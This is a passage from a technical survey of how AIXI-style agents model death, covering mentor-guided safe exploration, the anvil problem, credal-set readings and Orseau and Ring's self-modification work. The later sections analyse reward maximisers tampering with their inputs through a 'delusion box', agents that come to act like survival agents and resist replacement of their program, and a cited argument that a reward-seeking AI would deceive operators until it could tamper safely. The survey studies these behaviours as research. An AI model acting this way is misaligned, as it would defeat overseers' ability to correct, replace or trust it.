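where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. If this weight is one in a thousand, keeping the probability below 1% requires β = 0.99999. The designer does not need to describe E or even think of it, provided that the agent's class contains environments complex enough to detect it. This is a strong guarantee, but for AIXI's prior the weight could be so small that β would have to be almost exactly one. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period, which would raise the weight of the true environment before the agent takes over.

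The agent's value approaches at least the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. But it avoids beneficial new events as readily as harmful ones, and once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for large classes of environments.

Later work applies the same caution to other problems. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers agents that must stay close to a learned imitation of a trusted policy. An ordinary Bayesian imitation rules out only what the demonstrator is known never to do, whereas a pessimistic one also rules out what the demonstrator "might never do". *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds the probability of harm by the highest estimate from any sufficiently plausible theory. The bound is reliable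 only if the plausibility threshold is low enough to include the true theory, which again depends on that theory's prior weight.

A designer can also avoid choosing a prior probability of danger. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares Bayesian agents with one that plans for the worst case across safe and risky worlds without assigning a probability to either. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian prior was accurate, the worst-case agent behaved almost exactly like a Bayesian agent that always took the action it thought best. Worst-case planning therefore offers little advantage over an accurate prior, and is appealing when nobody knows how common the danger is.

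How long an agent needs its mentor depends on how well it can generalise. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with local generalisation. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, both the rate of asking and the total extra risk compared with the mentor fall to zero as the time horizon grows. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also collect reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Their agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's.

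## Whether the missing probability means death at all

The theorems about AIXI's growing confidence concern the missing probability, or semimeasure loss, of its mixture. They apply to death only if this missing probability measures the agent's chance of dying. Martin and colleagues hold that it does. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability and the chance of death tend to coincide, and propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. An agent whose lowest possible reward is 0 acts the same way under both readings, but any other agent may act in opposite ways under the two.

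### The case for death

Semimeasures entered the theory for reasons of computability, and Martin and colleagues wanted an interpretation that made sense for an agent. Death fits well because an agent that receives no percept can take no further action, semimeasures can express any pattern of risk over time, and Theorem 5 shows that the agent behaves as if it faced a familiar kind of trap.

Wyeth and Hutter make this reading exact. They prove that every semimeasure corresponds to one probability measure over all histories, finite and infinite, in which the probability that the history ends right after x is

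P(ends at x) = ν(x) − Σ_a ν(xa)

In the perilous environment, the history of an agent that always takes action 2 contains no percepts with probability 1/2, one percept with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities sum to one, so no probability is missing any more.

The case for reading missing probability as death is strongest for AIμ. If we stipulate that the true environment may stop sending percepts, the interaction ends when it does. "Death" is a fair name for that, so the theorems about AIμ need no further defence on this point. But AIXI's mixture is always missing some probability, even in an environment that will never stop. Wyeth's blog post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* points out that most results about AIXI assume a true environment without semimeasure loss, so only the agent's beliefs allow for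 an end.

### Programs that stop predicting

The mixture loses probability because some of its programs stop producing output. If we treat each program as a hypothesis about how the world works, the end of its output means the end of the interaction. But we can also treat the programs as forecasters. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in, describes a Bayesian mixture as a panel of experts whose posterior weights measure how far to trust each one. The mixture predicts nearly as well as its best expert, even if no expert describes the world correctly. On this view, AIXI need not assume that the world is a program, and a program can stop producing forecasts without predicting that the interaction will end.

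Wyeth calls the death reading "flawed in both directions". First, probability can go missing where there is no danger. Under the mixture, a history is most likely to end after a point that is simple to describe. For example, some programs copy an environment and stop after N cycles. A program can specify 1,048,576 (2^20) in a few bits, whereas a typical number of that size takes about 20. If the difference is ten bits, the program that stops at the round number has 1,024 times the weight of one that stops at a typical number nearby. The agent's "risk of death" therefore jumps when its cycle count reaches a power of two. Wyeth grants that the destruction of the agent's hardware may also be easy to describe, since it happens only once, but many other simple histories have nothing to do with destruction.

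Second, AIXI could expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. A program that simulates the physics of a laboratory will predict continuing darkness from a crushed camera. AIXI might instead expect to go on watching events that its actions no longer affect. Wyeth mentions often picturing the aftermath of death in these same two ways.

AIXI may still act sensibly in such cases. A blank percept that repeats forever with reward 0 is the death-state of Theorem 5, so the agent gives it the same value as missing probability. The agent's caution depends on the reward it expects to receive with the blank percepts. In the running example with x = 2, suppose a fatal outcome of action 2 leads to blank percepts with reward b. Always taking action 2 is then worth 2/3 + (2/3) × b. If b is above 1/2, this exceeds the safe policy's value of 1, and the agent takes the risk even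 though it correctly predicts what will happen to its hardware.

### An agent outside its world

Both directions of the objection come from AIXI's dualism. AIXI stands outside its world, like the video game player in the earlier comparison, and *Embedded Agency* describes its environment as having a slot that the agent fits into. The survey contrasts such a player with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can alter or destroy the process by which she decides.

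When AIXI evaluates an action, it assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle, whichever environment is the true one. An environment can ignore those actions, but AIXI's formula cannot represent an environment that changes how AIXI chooses them. No environment in the class can contain an exact copy of AIXI either, because a program can compute each of these environments or approximate it from below, but can do neither for AIXI.

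A missing percept is an odd way to represent the destruction of a machine, because AIXI, as mathematically defined, does not run on one. The semimeasure loss describes an interaction that stops, without specifying why.

### The anvil problem

Critics call one consequence of this dualism the anvil problem. An agent built on AIXI's principles might drop an anvil on its own hardware, because none of its hypotheses identifies that hardware as what does its thinking. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the dispute as a dialogue between Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and a critic who combines Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments with some of Bensinger's own.

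Xia first proposes training the agent to keep away from danger by having a supervisor lower the reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil or approaches a cliff. The critic replies that this teaches AIXI to predict the supervisor, who may not recognise an unfamiliar danger. AIXI may also notice that punishments come only when the supervisor's hands are near the button, and correctly infer that nobody will punish it if the hands are gone. And small punishments near the edge do not rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, so AIXI might consider it worth jumping to find out.

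Xia then suggests adding a symbol for death, or programs that halt. The critic answers that a lifetime of ordinary percepts gives AIXI little reason to expect either. The simplest program that fits those percepts probably produces more of the same, because a special rule for stopping would make it longer.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. In a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, Wyeth points out that AIXI's mixture already includes programs that run forever without further output, and that an end to the percepts may sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. Another commenter disputes the claim about simplicity, arguing that once AIXI has learned how matter behaves, a program that predicts clear pictures from a crushed camera needs extra bits to make an exception for that one object. This seems right, although the shorter program probably predicts darkness rather than an end to the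 percepts.

According to several replies, AIXI could learn to protect its body without understanding that the body is its own. Xia argues that AIXI can discover that its actions achieve less when a motor fails, and so learn to look after its motors. The critic objects that AIXI might expect to influence the world by another route once its body is gone, much as some people believe that a mind survives the death of its brain. But each partial failure that weakens the agent is evidence against that hypothesis. In another comment, Wyeth reports that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand write on paper and build a model of its hardware from the visible results of its actions.

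The most persuasive example comes from a commenter who imagines one AIXI agent running on several machines that share data, each in a different city. When a machine breaks, the agent can no longer observe or act in that city. It can survive these losses and learn from them, and if controlling a city helps it earn reward, it has a reason to guard the remaining machines. It can also extrapolate to the loss of the last one. A second commenter asks why the agent should care about the machines as anything more than useful allies, but it doesn't need to care about them in any other way to avoid anvils.

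These replies make it plausible that AIXI would learn to treat damage to its sensors and motors as something to avoid, but they do not guarantee that it would learn this before its first fatal experiment. This is the same difficulty as with the cliff, and human learners face it too. One of Bensinger's commenters remarks that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago without supervision.

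Damage that changes the agent's decisions is harder to model. If a magnet corrupts a physical agent's memory, the agent will choose differently afterwards, but AIXI's formula assumes that it will always choose correctly from its true history. A commenter suggests that the mixture contains a program that nearly captures this kind of damage. The program ignores AIXI's actions after some point and hands control to a subroutine that behaves like AIXI, so AIXI could foresee that an anvil would ruin the subroutine. But the subroutine can only approximate AIXI, and before the damage occurs, the mixture would have to give this program more weight than simpler ones that fit the percepts equally well.

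In the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions an argument that carefully redefining AIXI's off-policy behaviour may solve the problem in practice. Off-policy behaviour is what an agent does after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen, as when a fault has changed the signal to a motor. Bensinger prefers a deeper change, in which the agent would consider hypotheses about a whole world, together with "bridge hypotheses" that specify which physical events in that world correspond to its experiences. Bensinger concedes that this proposal is still informal.

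### Agents that model their own actions

Other researchers have kept the mathematics of AIXI but made the agent's own actions part of what it predicts. The most direct version, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if the same laws produced both. Wyeth and Hutter analyse it in their paper on embeddedness.

Such a mixture can also lose probability at the points where an action should come next. Joint AIXI does not count this loss as a risk, although the loss looks like a natural way to represent an agent that has ceased to act. When joint AIXI evaluates an action, it assumes that the action occurs and predicts only the percept that follows. Probability lost before the action still affects the weights of the hypotheses.

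Joint AIXI also gives up the guarantee of learning to predict percepts whatever actions the agent takes. In an environment where every percept repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1, AIXI's usual mixture learns this pattern for any sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences the joint mixture's probability for the correct percepts falls towards zero. These sequences are incomputable and chosen to make the joint mixture fail, and joint AIXI itself may never produce one.

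Reflective AIXI is a variant of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that have access to that same oracle, and it randomises where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. This lets the agent belong to the class of things it reasons about, so it can consider worlds that contain agents of its own kind, which removes one of the barriers behind the anvil problem. The oracle also turns defective semimeasures into proper probability measures, so no missing probability remains to be interpreted as death. Wyeth notes that choosing a reflective oracle amounts to choosing how to fill in the missing probability. Once it is filled in, the agent can represent its death only through what it expects to perceive.

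*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its later actions and picks the best current action given those predictions. AIXI always assumes that its future choices will be optimal, but an agent that predicts its choices could, in principle, learn that they get worse after certain kinds of damage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends self-prediction to agents that form beliefs about a "universe" containing both themselves and their surroundings. The paper uses self-prediction mainly to let agents predict one another, since an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do.

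Self-modelling thus makes it easier to state that an agent is vulnerable, but the agent still needs evidence or a suitable prior to believe that a particular anvil is dangerous. Wyeth and Hutter add that reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, and that nobody knows how it would treat improvements to itself.

### The missing probability as ignorance

If a silent program has merely failed to predict, the agent needs a way to act on an incomplete forecast. Wyeth and Hutter take one from the theory of imprecise probability, which uses a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, when the evidence does not single out one.

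The credal set of a semimeasure ν is its core, which contains every probability measure p such that

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

Each member of the credal set keeps the probability that ν assigns and distributes the missing part in its own way. Probability missing after a history x can go to any continuation of x. In the earlier mixture of three programs, the next symbol after 00 was 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/10, and 2/5 was missing. A member can therefore give 0 any probability from 1/2 to 9/10, and it gives the rest to 1.

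To value a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

C = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

At each level b, we take the probability that ν gives to a utility of at least b, and we add up these probabilities over all levels. For an ordinary probability measure, the result is the expected utility. For a semimeasure, the probability that went missing after x counts at level b only if every continuation of x has a utility of at least b. (A second term extends the formula to negative utilities.)

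The Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility that any member of the credal set gives. Wyeth pictures an adversary named Murphy, who moves each piece of missing probability to the worst continuation available. If utility is discounted reward, the worst continuation brings the lowest possible reward, r_min, in every remaining cycle. With V for the recursive value and D for the expected share of discount weight that falls after the percepts stop, this gives

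C(h) = V(h) + r_min × D(h)

This is the earlier formula for a death-state, with the lowest possible reward, r_min, as the death reward. If r_min is 0, the Choquet value equals the recursive value, as Wyeth and Hutter prove in their Theorem 11. For a policy that risks silence, the Choquet value is higher than the recursive value if r_min is positive and lower if r_min is negative.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that a Choquet agent can be treated as an ordinary expected utility maximiser that assigns each finite history the utility of its worst continuation. The converse fails because, under the death reading, a designer may give the end of a history some other utility, such as a death reward of 1/2 when rewards run from 0 to 1, and no Choquet integral of this kind reproduces that choice.

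### The running example with two rewards

The only possible rewards in the perilous environment are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter observe that, because a reward of 0 is impossible, the Choquet value of always taking action 2 exceeds its recursive value of 2/3. They do not give the Choquet value, but we can calculate it from the definition.

Every endless history has a discounted return of at least 1, because no reward is below 1. All levels up to 1 therefore have probability 1 and together contribute 1. Reaching a level between 1 and 3/2 takes one reward of 2, which the agent receives with probability 1/2. These levels span 1/2, so they contribute 1/4. The levels from 3/2 to 7/4 take two rewards of 2, which has probability 1/4, and they span 1/4, so they contribute 1/16. The total is

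C = 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3

The formula with r_min gives the same result, 2/3 + 1 × 2/3. Always taking action 1 is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers the risky policy. If no percept arrives after action 2, the worst case it considers is a reward of 1 forever, the same as it would get from the safe policy.

If the designer lists 0 as a possible reward, the risky policy is worth 2/3 again and the agent plays safe, even if the environment never sends a 0. Listing a reward of −1 lowers the policy's value to zero. The agent's caution therefore depends on the lowest listed reward under the credal reading, and on where the designer put the zero of the reward scale under the death reading. The credal reading seems no less arbitrary, although the designer does at least have to specify a lowest possible reward.

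### Adding a constant to the rewards

The sensitivity to adding a constant does disappear. Wyeth and Hutter do not work this out, but it takes one line. If we add c to every possible reward, V rises by c × S, where S is the expected share of discount weight before the percepts stop, and r_min rises by c. Since S + D = 1, the new Choquet value is

V + c × S + (r_min + c) × D = C + c

Every policy gains the same amount, so the agent makes the same choice. The table shows the running example with x = 2, before and after subtracting 2 from every reward. Its last row uses the normalised environment, in which action 2 always brings its reward.

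| Reading | Safe policy | Risky policy | Choice | Safe policy, minus 2 | Risky policy, minus 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Safe | −1 | 0 | Risky |
| Credal set, lowest reward originally 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe | −1 | −4/3 | Safe |
| Credal set, lowest reward originally 1 | 1 | 4/3 | Risky | −1 | −2/3 | Risky |
| Normalised | 1 | 2 | Risky | −1 | 0 | Risky |

The agent's choices differ before and after the change only under the death reading. The credal reading also rules out death-seeking in the sense of Martin and colleagues. An action after which a percept is certain not to arrive has value r_min, the lowest possible value, so the agent never strictly prefers it. The agent may be indifferent, though. If 1 is the only possible reward, safe and fatal actions both have value 1, and the agent has no reason to avoid the fatal ones.

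The theorems about AIXI's falling estimate of its risk of death also mean something different. The mixture's loss still tends to zero under the same conditions, but this now means that the agent's forecasts become complete. That is not counterintuitive, because each new percept eliminates the programs that stopped producing output before it, and the credal set narrows.

### What a computer can approximate from below

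The credal reading has a technical advantage. The probability that a history ends at x is ν(x) minus the summed probabilities of x's continuations. A computer can approximate both terms from below, but as its estimates rise, their difference may go up or down. Giving finite histories their own utilities brings these differences into the value function, so in general a computer can no longer approximate the value function from below.

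The Choquet integral avoids the problem. With discounted rewards, one can subtract r_min from every reward to make the lowest 0, compute the recursive value, and add r_min back. The recursive value of non-negative rewards never falls as the estimates of ν rise, so this works even if the original rewards were negative. Wyeth and Hutter prove the general result for any continuous, non-negative utility function that a computer can approximate from below.

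They describe the practical benefit as limited. Leike and Hutter's construction of an approximately optimal AIXI needs only a weaker property, that the estimates eventually settle. The stronger property can help show that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded computing time and program length, converges to AIXI. This convenience is a reason to use the Choquet integral, but it is poor evidence about what the missing probability means.

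### Giving the probability back

Solomonoff normalisation suggests a third reading, in which the missing probability is unallocated. The normalised mixture is one member of the credal set. In the example with three programs, it assigns probability 5/6 to a 0, which lies between the set's limits of 1/2 and 9/10.

Wyeth sees some support for this reading in a result about prediction. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while an adversary chooses the others. Solomonoff's mixture may never learn the repetition, but the normalised mixture does. Joint AIXI's trouble with the copying environment follows from the same theorem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that normalising joint AIXI's mixture lets it learn any deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, but they think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance.

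Discarding the silent programs' share improves predictions in these cases, but it should make them worse if silence usually meant that the sequence was about to end. However, the theorems assume a sequence that never ends, so they don't show how to treat an environment that might really stop, such as the perilous one, where normalisation removes a real danger from the predictions.

There are other ways to redistribute the probability. Wyeth suggests it may be more natural to normalise each program's predictions separately and then adjust the programs' weights. Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical method, and no method that a computer could approximate from below.

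### Whether to assume the worst

The credal set alone does not determine the agent's choice. If the possible rewards in the running example are 0, 1 and 2, the risky policy's expected value ranges from 2/3 to 2 across the set, while the safe policy's value is 1. The agent plays safe only because the Choquet integral selects the worst member of the set. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the loss as ignorance does not in itself justify such pessimism, and they suggest looking for a normalisation with a better philosophical foundation.

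Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism under uncertainty, but notes that Vanessa Kosoy has argued for it. The universal mixture may also contain some pessimism already. For any history that is simple to describe, a short program can behave normally throughout that history and then send the worst possible percepts for ever, and the mixture gives this program considerable weight. But an equally short program sends the best possible percepts instead, so Wyeth suggests that the mixture may act more like the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases.

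A reader of Wyeth's post offers a more practical argument. An agent can't steer outcomes it knows nothing about, so those outcomes will probably be about average, which is much worse than what the agent achieves where it can plan. This supports moderate pessimism, but not assuming the worst.

If the Hurwicz rule gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best, the risky policy is worth 2 − 4α/3, and the agent plays safe when α is above 3/4. As calculated earlier, the same policy is worth 2 − 4w/3 to a Bayesian agent that gives weight w to the perilous environment and the rest to its normalised version. In this example, a degree of pessimism about silence therefore has the same effect on the first choice as an equal degree of belief that silence is fatal. After that, w falls each time the agent survives, while α stays the same because it is part of the decision rule.

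## Death as the loss of the agent's program

An agent that runs on real hardware could also die while percepts keep arriving, if something rewrites the program that chooses its actions. Missing probability and the death-state cannot describe this case, because both concern what the agent receives and assume that its way of choosing never changes. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied it in two companion papers. *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) lets the environment read the agent's code, and *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) lets it rewrite the code as well. Orseau and Ring argue that a reward-maximising agent that can tamper with its own reward signal may behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

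They offer these results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs, and some of the arguments need repair.

Orseau explains the motive in Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). The usual framework is safe to use only as long as nothing, such as heat, a drug or an intruder, can change how the agent computes.

### A program that the environment can rewrite

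Ring and Orseau divide the agent into its program, which is text stored in the environment, and an imaginary device that runs the program and completes any computation instantly. In each cycle, the device runs the current program on the history to produce an action and a proposed next program. The environment then returns a percept and the program that will actually run next, which may differ from the proposed one.

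Unlike AIXI, an agent in this set-up has to predict which program will be running in each possible future and what that program will do, but it judges the results by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concluded that the option of self-modification is harmless only to agents that plan this way.

Death here means that the agent's program changes into one that no longer pursues the agent's utility. The new program still receives percepts and acts, and the original program includes the resulting utility in its planning. Death therefore does not automatically have a value of zero. If the new program would earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle, a reward maximiser values being replaced at 0.9 per cycle. Death can also be temporary, because the environment may later restore the original program.

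Orseau and Ring assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and say that this loses no generality. That is correct in their set-up because percepts never stop, but the range would matter if death were modelled as missing probability.

The two papers compare five agents, which differ only in their utility and in the weight they give to future cycles.

| Agent | Utility in one cycle | Future cycles that count |
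|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward | The next m cycles, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All, with half the weight for each further cycle |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m cycles, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history | Only the cycle m steps ahead |
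| Survival | 1 if its program is the original one, otherwise 0 | The next m cycles, equally |

### The Simpleton Gambit

In the first paper, only the agent can change its program. Orseau and Ring argue that it has no need to do so without outside pressure, because it can simulate any better program and take the same actions. It does not adopt a worse program because it foresees the poor results.

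An environment that reads an agent's code can pressure the agent to change it by rewarding the change. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Simpleton Gambit, in which a trusted scientist offers you endless bliss in return for removing part of your brain, which would leave you as intelligent as a stone. In the formal version, an agent receives a reward of 1 for ever if it turns itself into a "simpleton", a program that always takes action 0.

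Let p be the agent's probability that the offer is genuine, and r̄ the average reward it would earn by refusing a genuine offer. Accepting is worth at least p per cycle, since a false offer can at worst bring a reward of 0. Refusing is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), since no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore accepts, at the latest, when

p > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that knows its environment accepts a genuine offer of more reward in exchange for becoming a simpleton. A reward maximiser has no reason to protect its program except the reward it can collect with it, so it gives up the program much as it would enter a death-state whose reward is higher than anything else available.

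The goal-seeking agent accepts the change to its program if it has exhausted every other way of reaching its goal. The knowledge-seeking agent accepts if it can see something new only by becoming a simpleton. Orseau and Ring could not settle whether the prediction-seeking agent accepts. A version that knows its environment accepts if the change makes its observations easy to predict. A learning version will predict well after a limited number of mistakes anyway, and may have little left to gain by the time it understands the offer. The survival agent always refuses, because its utility is zero once its program has changed, and no reward can make up for that.

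The Gambit also creates a problem for the usual measure of optimality, which gives a learning agent and an informed agent the same history and counts how often they choose differently. An agent could score perfectly by becoming a simpleton in the first cycle, because an informed agent with that history would be a simpleton too. Orseau and Ring instead compare the learner with an informed agent that has kept its program. By this standard, no reward maximiser is optimal in every environment. If it always refuses the offer, it loses when the offer is genuine, but accepting a false offer may leave it earning nothing for ever, unable to change course. They found no formal definition of optimality that avoids such problems.

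### The delusion box

The second paper adds a device for self-deception. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a small program to the box, which applies the program to the incoming percept before the agent receives it. The box initially leaves percepts unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program.

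The box stands for any shortcut an intelligent machine might use to interfere with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. Ring and Orseau first study the box for agents whose programs nobody can change.

A reward maximiser sets the box to output a reward of 1 in every cycle (Statement 1). The calculation is the same as for the Gambit, with P(DB), the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, in place of p. Using the box is worth more than P(DB) × 1, and not using it is worth less than P(DB) × r̄ + 1 − P(DB), so the agent uses it no later than when

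P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is 2/3 if the agent earns 0.5 per cycle by honest means, and 91% if it earns 0.9. These figures are upper limits, because the argument assumes that an attempt to use the box earns nothing if there is no box. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, it has a reason to try whenever the box has any chance of existing.

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box (Statement 2), because the box can display the observations that count as success sooner than real work could produce them. Each cycle of delay halves the utility. If the box needs three cycles and the real task needs ten, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent has the box emit a sequence that the agent can predict without error (Statement 3).

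Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser's behaviour to drug use. This agent overwrites only its reward and can still observe the world, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which leaves them blind.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box (Statement 4). Suppose eight environments, all with the box, are equally probable, and three binary observations of the inner environment would identify the true one. Each observation halves the total weight of the remaining environments, so three observations reduce it from 1 to 1/8 and raise the agent's utility from −1 to −1/8. A percept the agent has written itself fits all eight environments equally well and leaves the utility at −1. Orseau explains in Muehlhauser's interview that the agent already knows whatever it would put into the box, so the result cannot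 be new knowledge.

### The survival agent stops exploring

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. Their survival agent has a utility of 1 in cycle t if its program c_t is the original c_0, and 0 otherwise. The delusion box does not directly help this agent, because the box can alter observations and rewards but not the program that the environment returns. Ring and Orseau think it is intuitively clear that the agent would not use the box unless the environment attacked agents for not using it.

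A survival agent will stop exploring in some environments (Statement 5), even though learning about its surroundings helps it foresee danger. In Ring and Orseau's example, action 1 leaves the program alone, while action 0 deletes it for one cycle, after which the environment restores it. The agent loses one cycle of utility each time it takes action 0. Once it considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action's effect later changes.

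Unlike the cliff in the earlier example, action 0 does no lasting harm, so the agent can try it and learn from the result. The agent stops exploring because it has almost nothing to gain. If it is sure that action 1 keeps its program intact, it already expects the highest possible utility. Exploring could help only if the agent doubted that its present routine was safe, and a long run of safe cycles removes that doubt.

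### Why a reward maximiser can act like a survival agent

Statement 6 concerns a reward maximiser with a delusion box and a program that the environment can rewrite. Ring and Orseau argue that it is equivalent to a survival agent under these conditions:

- The agent knows its environment.
- Its program can only ever be the original, c_0, or a simpleton, A_0.
- The simpleton always takes the same inner action, sets the box to output 0, and proposes itself as the next program.
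- The agent can overwrite its reward without losing any information about the inner environment, including the true reward.

The two agents weight future cycles in the same way, so only their utilities need to be compared. The reward in cycle t depends on c_(t−1), the program that the environment returned in the previous cycle and that runs in cycle t. Ring and Orseau argue that the reward is 1 exactly when c_(t−1) = c_0.

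Suppose the original program runs. It can set the box to output 1, and a reward below 1 would contradict the assumption that the program is optimal. So the reward is 1.

Now suppose the reward is 1. If the original program had not run, the simpleton would have, and the reward would have been 0. So the original program ran.

The reward maximiser therefore receives a reward of 1 in each cycle in which its original program runs and 0 in every other cycle. This is the survival agent's utility, except that the indices differ by one. The survival agent's definition uses c_t, the program at the end of the cycle, while the argument uses c_(t−1), the program at its start. A reward maximiser that looks m + 1 cycles ahead therefore matches a survival agent that looks m cycles ahead.

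The first half of the argument is also weaker than it appears, because it covers only histories in which the agent has already set the box to 1. A survival agent that ignores the box keeps its program but may receive much less reward, so the two utilities are not the same function of the history. The conclusion about behaviour still holds, for a slightly different reason. Under any policy, the total reward is at most the number of cycles in which the original program runs. The agent can always reach this maximum by setting the box to 1, which does not affect its safety because the inner environment has no access to the setting. To maximise reward, the agent must therefore maximise the expected number of cycles in which its original program runs. It then acts in the inner environment as a survival agent would, and the two can differ only in how they set the box.

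### What happens without each condition

In a small example that shows how much depends on the conditions, the agent plans for ten cycles. A safe action brings a true reward of 0.2 and never endangers the program. A risky action brings a true reward of 1, followed by a 10% chance that the environment permanently replaces the program. If the agent always takes the risky action, its original program runs for an average of 6.5 of the ten cycles. The figures are expected total rewards.

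| Situation | Always safe | Always risky | Reward maximiser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, replacement earns 0 | 10 | 6.5 | Safe |
| No box, replacement earns 0 | 2 | 6.5 | Risky |
| Box, replacement earns 0.5 | 10 | 8.3 | Safe |
| Box, replacement earns 1 | 10 | 10 | Tie |

A survival agent chooses the safe action in every row.

Without the box, the first half of the argument fails because the original program can earn less than 1 even while it is running. The true rewards then affect the agent's choice, and the agent in the example accepts the danger to get them. The box makes the agent cautious because it leaves survival as the only reason to take a risk.

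If the agent does not know its environment, the same half fails until the agent discovers the box. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning reward maximiser will behave similarly and become identical to a survival agent in the limit. They give no proof, and their Statement 5 gives reason to doubt it. Learning agents with different utilities try different actions and may stop exploring at different times, so they may never agree about which actions are dangerous. A reward maximiser may also lose its program while it is still earning rewards without the box.

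The second half of the argument fails if a third program is possible, such as a short one that only sets the box to 1 and avoids danger. A reward of 1 would then not prove that the original program is running. The reward maximiser is indifferent between keeping its own program and switching to this one, and prefers to switch if the new program is better at avoiding danger. A survival agent would resist the change in either case. This is the Simpleton Gambit again, which the reward maximiser accepts and the survival agent refuses. The equivalence therefore holds only if no available replacement is good at collecting reward.

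The replacement's reward does not have to be exactly 0. Suppose that it earns a constant s per cycle, and let N be the expected number of cycles, out of m, in which the original program runs. The expected total reward is

s × m + (1 − s) × N

For any s below 1, this rises with N, so the agent still maximises its expected survival, as in the third row of the table. At s = 1, it no longer depends on N, and the agent has no reason to survive. If the replacement's reward varies with the circumstances, the reward maximiser, unlike a survival agent, also cares about when and where the change happens.

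The condition about information also matters. If the agent could set its reward to 1 only by blocking its view of the inner environment, it would have to choose between full reward now and the observations that would help it survive.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related argument that applies even when no box is within reach. It compares a reward-seeking AI to a grizzly bear that performs tricks for fish until it realises it can take them. The mere possibility of tampering with its reward later would give such an AI a strong reason to preserve itself and deceive its operators until it can tamper safely. This argument also assumes that nothing else would secure the reward if the AI were gone.

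### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Ring and Orseau say that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also come to resemble survival agents, but less closely. Both must blind themselves to the environment to use the delusion box, so they cannot see danger coming.

The goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to display its goal. It might instead pursue the goal in the inner environment, unless that is too dangerous. The choice depends on the goal. Either way, the agent has limited interest in survival, because it can reach the goal only once and gains nothing from an intact program afterwards.

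For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau consider a replacement that passes on the inner environment's observations unchanged. If the world is complex, these observations cause many prediction errors, so the agent has a reason to avoid replacement. But it also makes errors when it observes the world itself, which is how it would learn to live longer. Ring and Orseau suspect that the agent will find the box very attractive. A death-state should appeal to it even more, because it would receive the same percept forever and could predict it every time. In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau says that an agent seeking perfect prediction might jump into such a trap, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent gives it no value.

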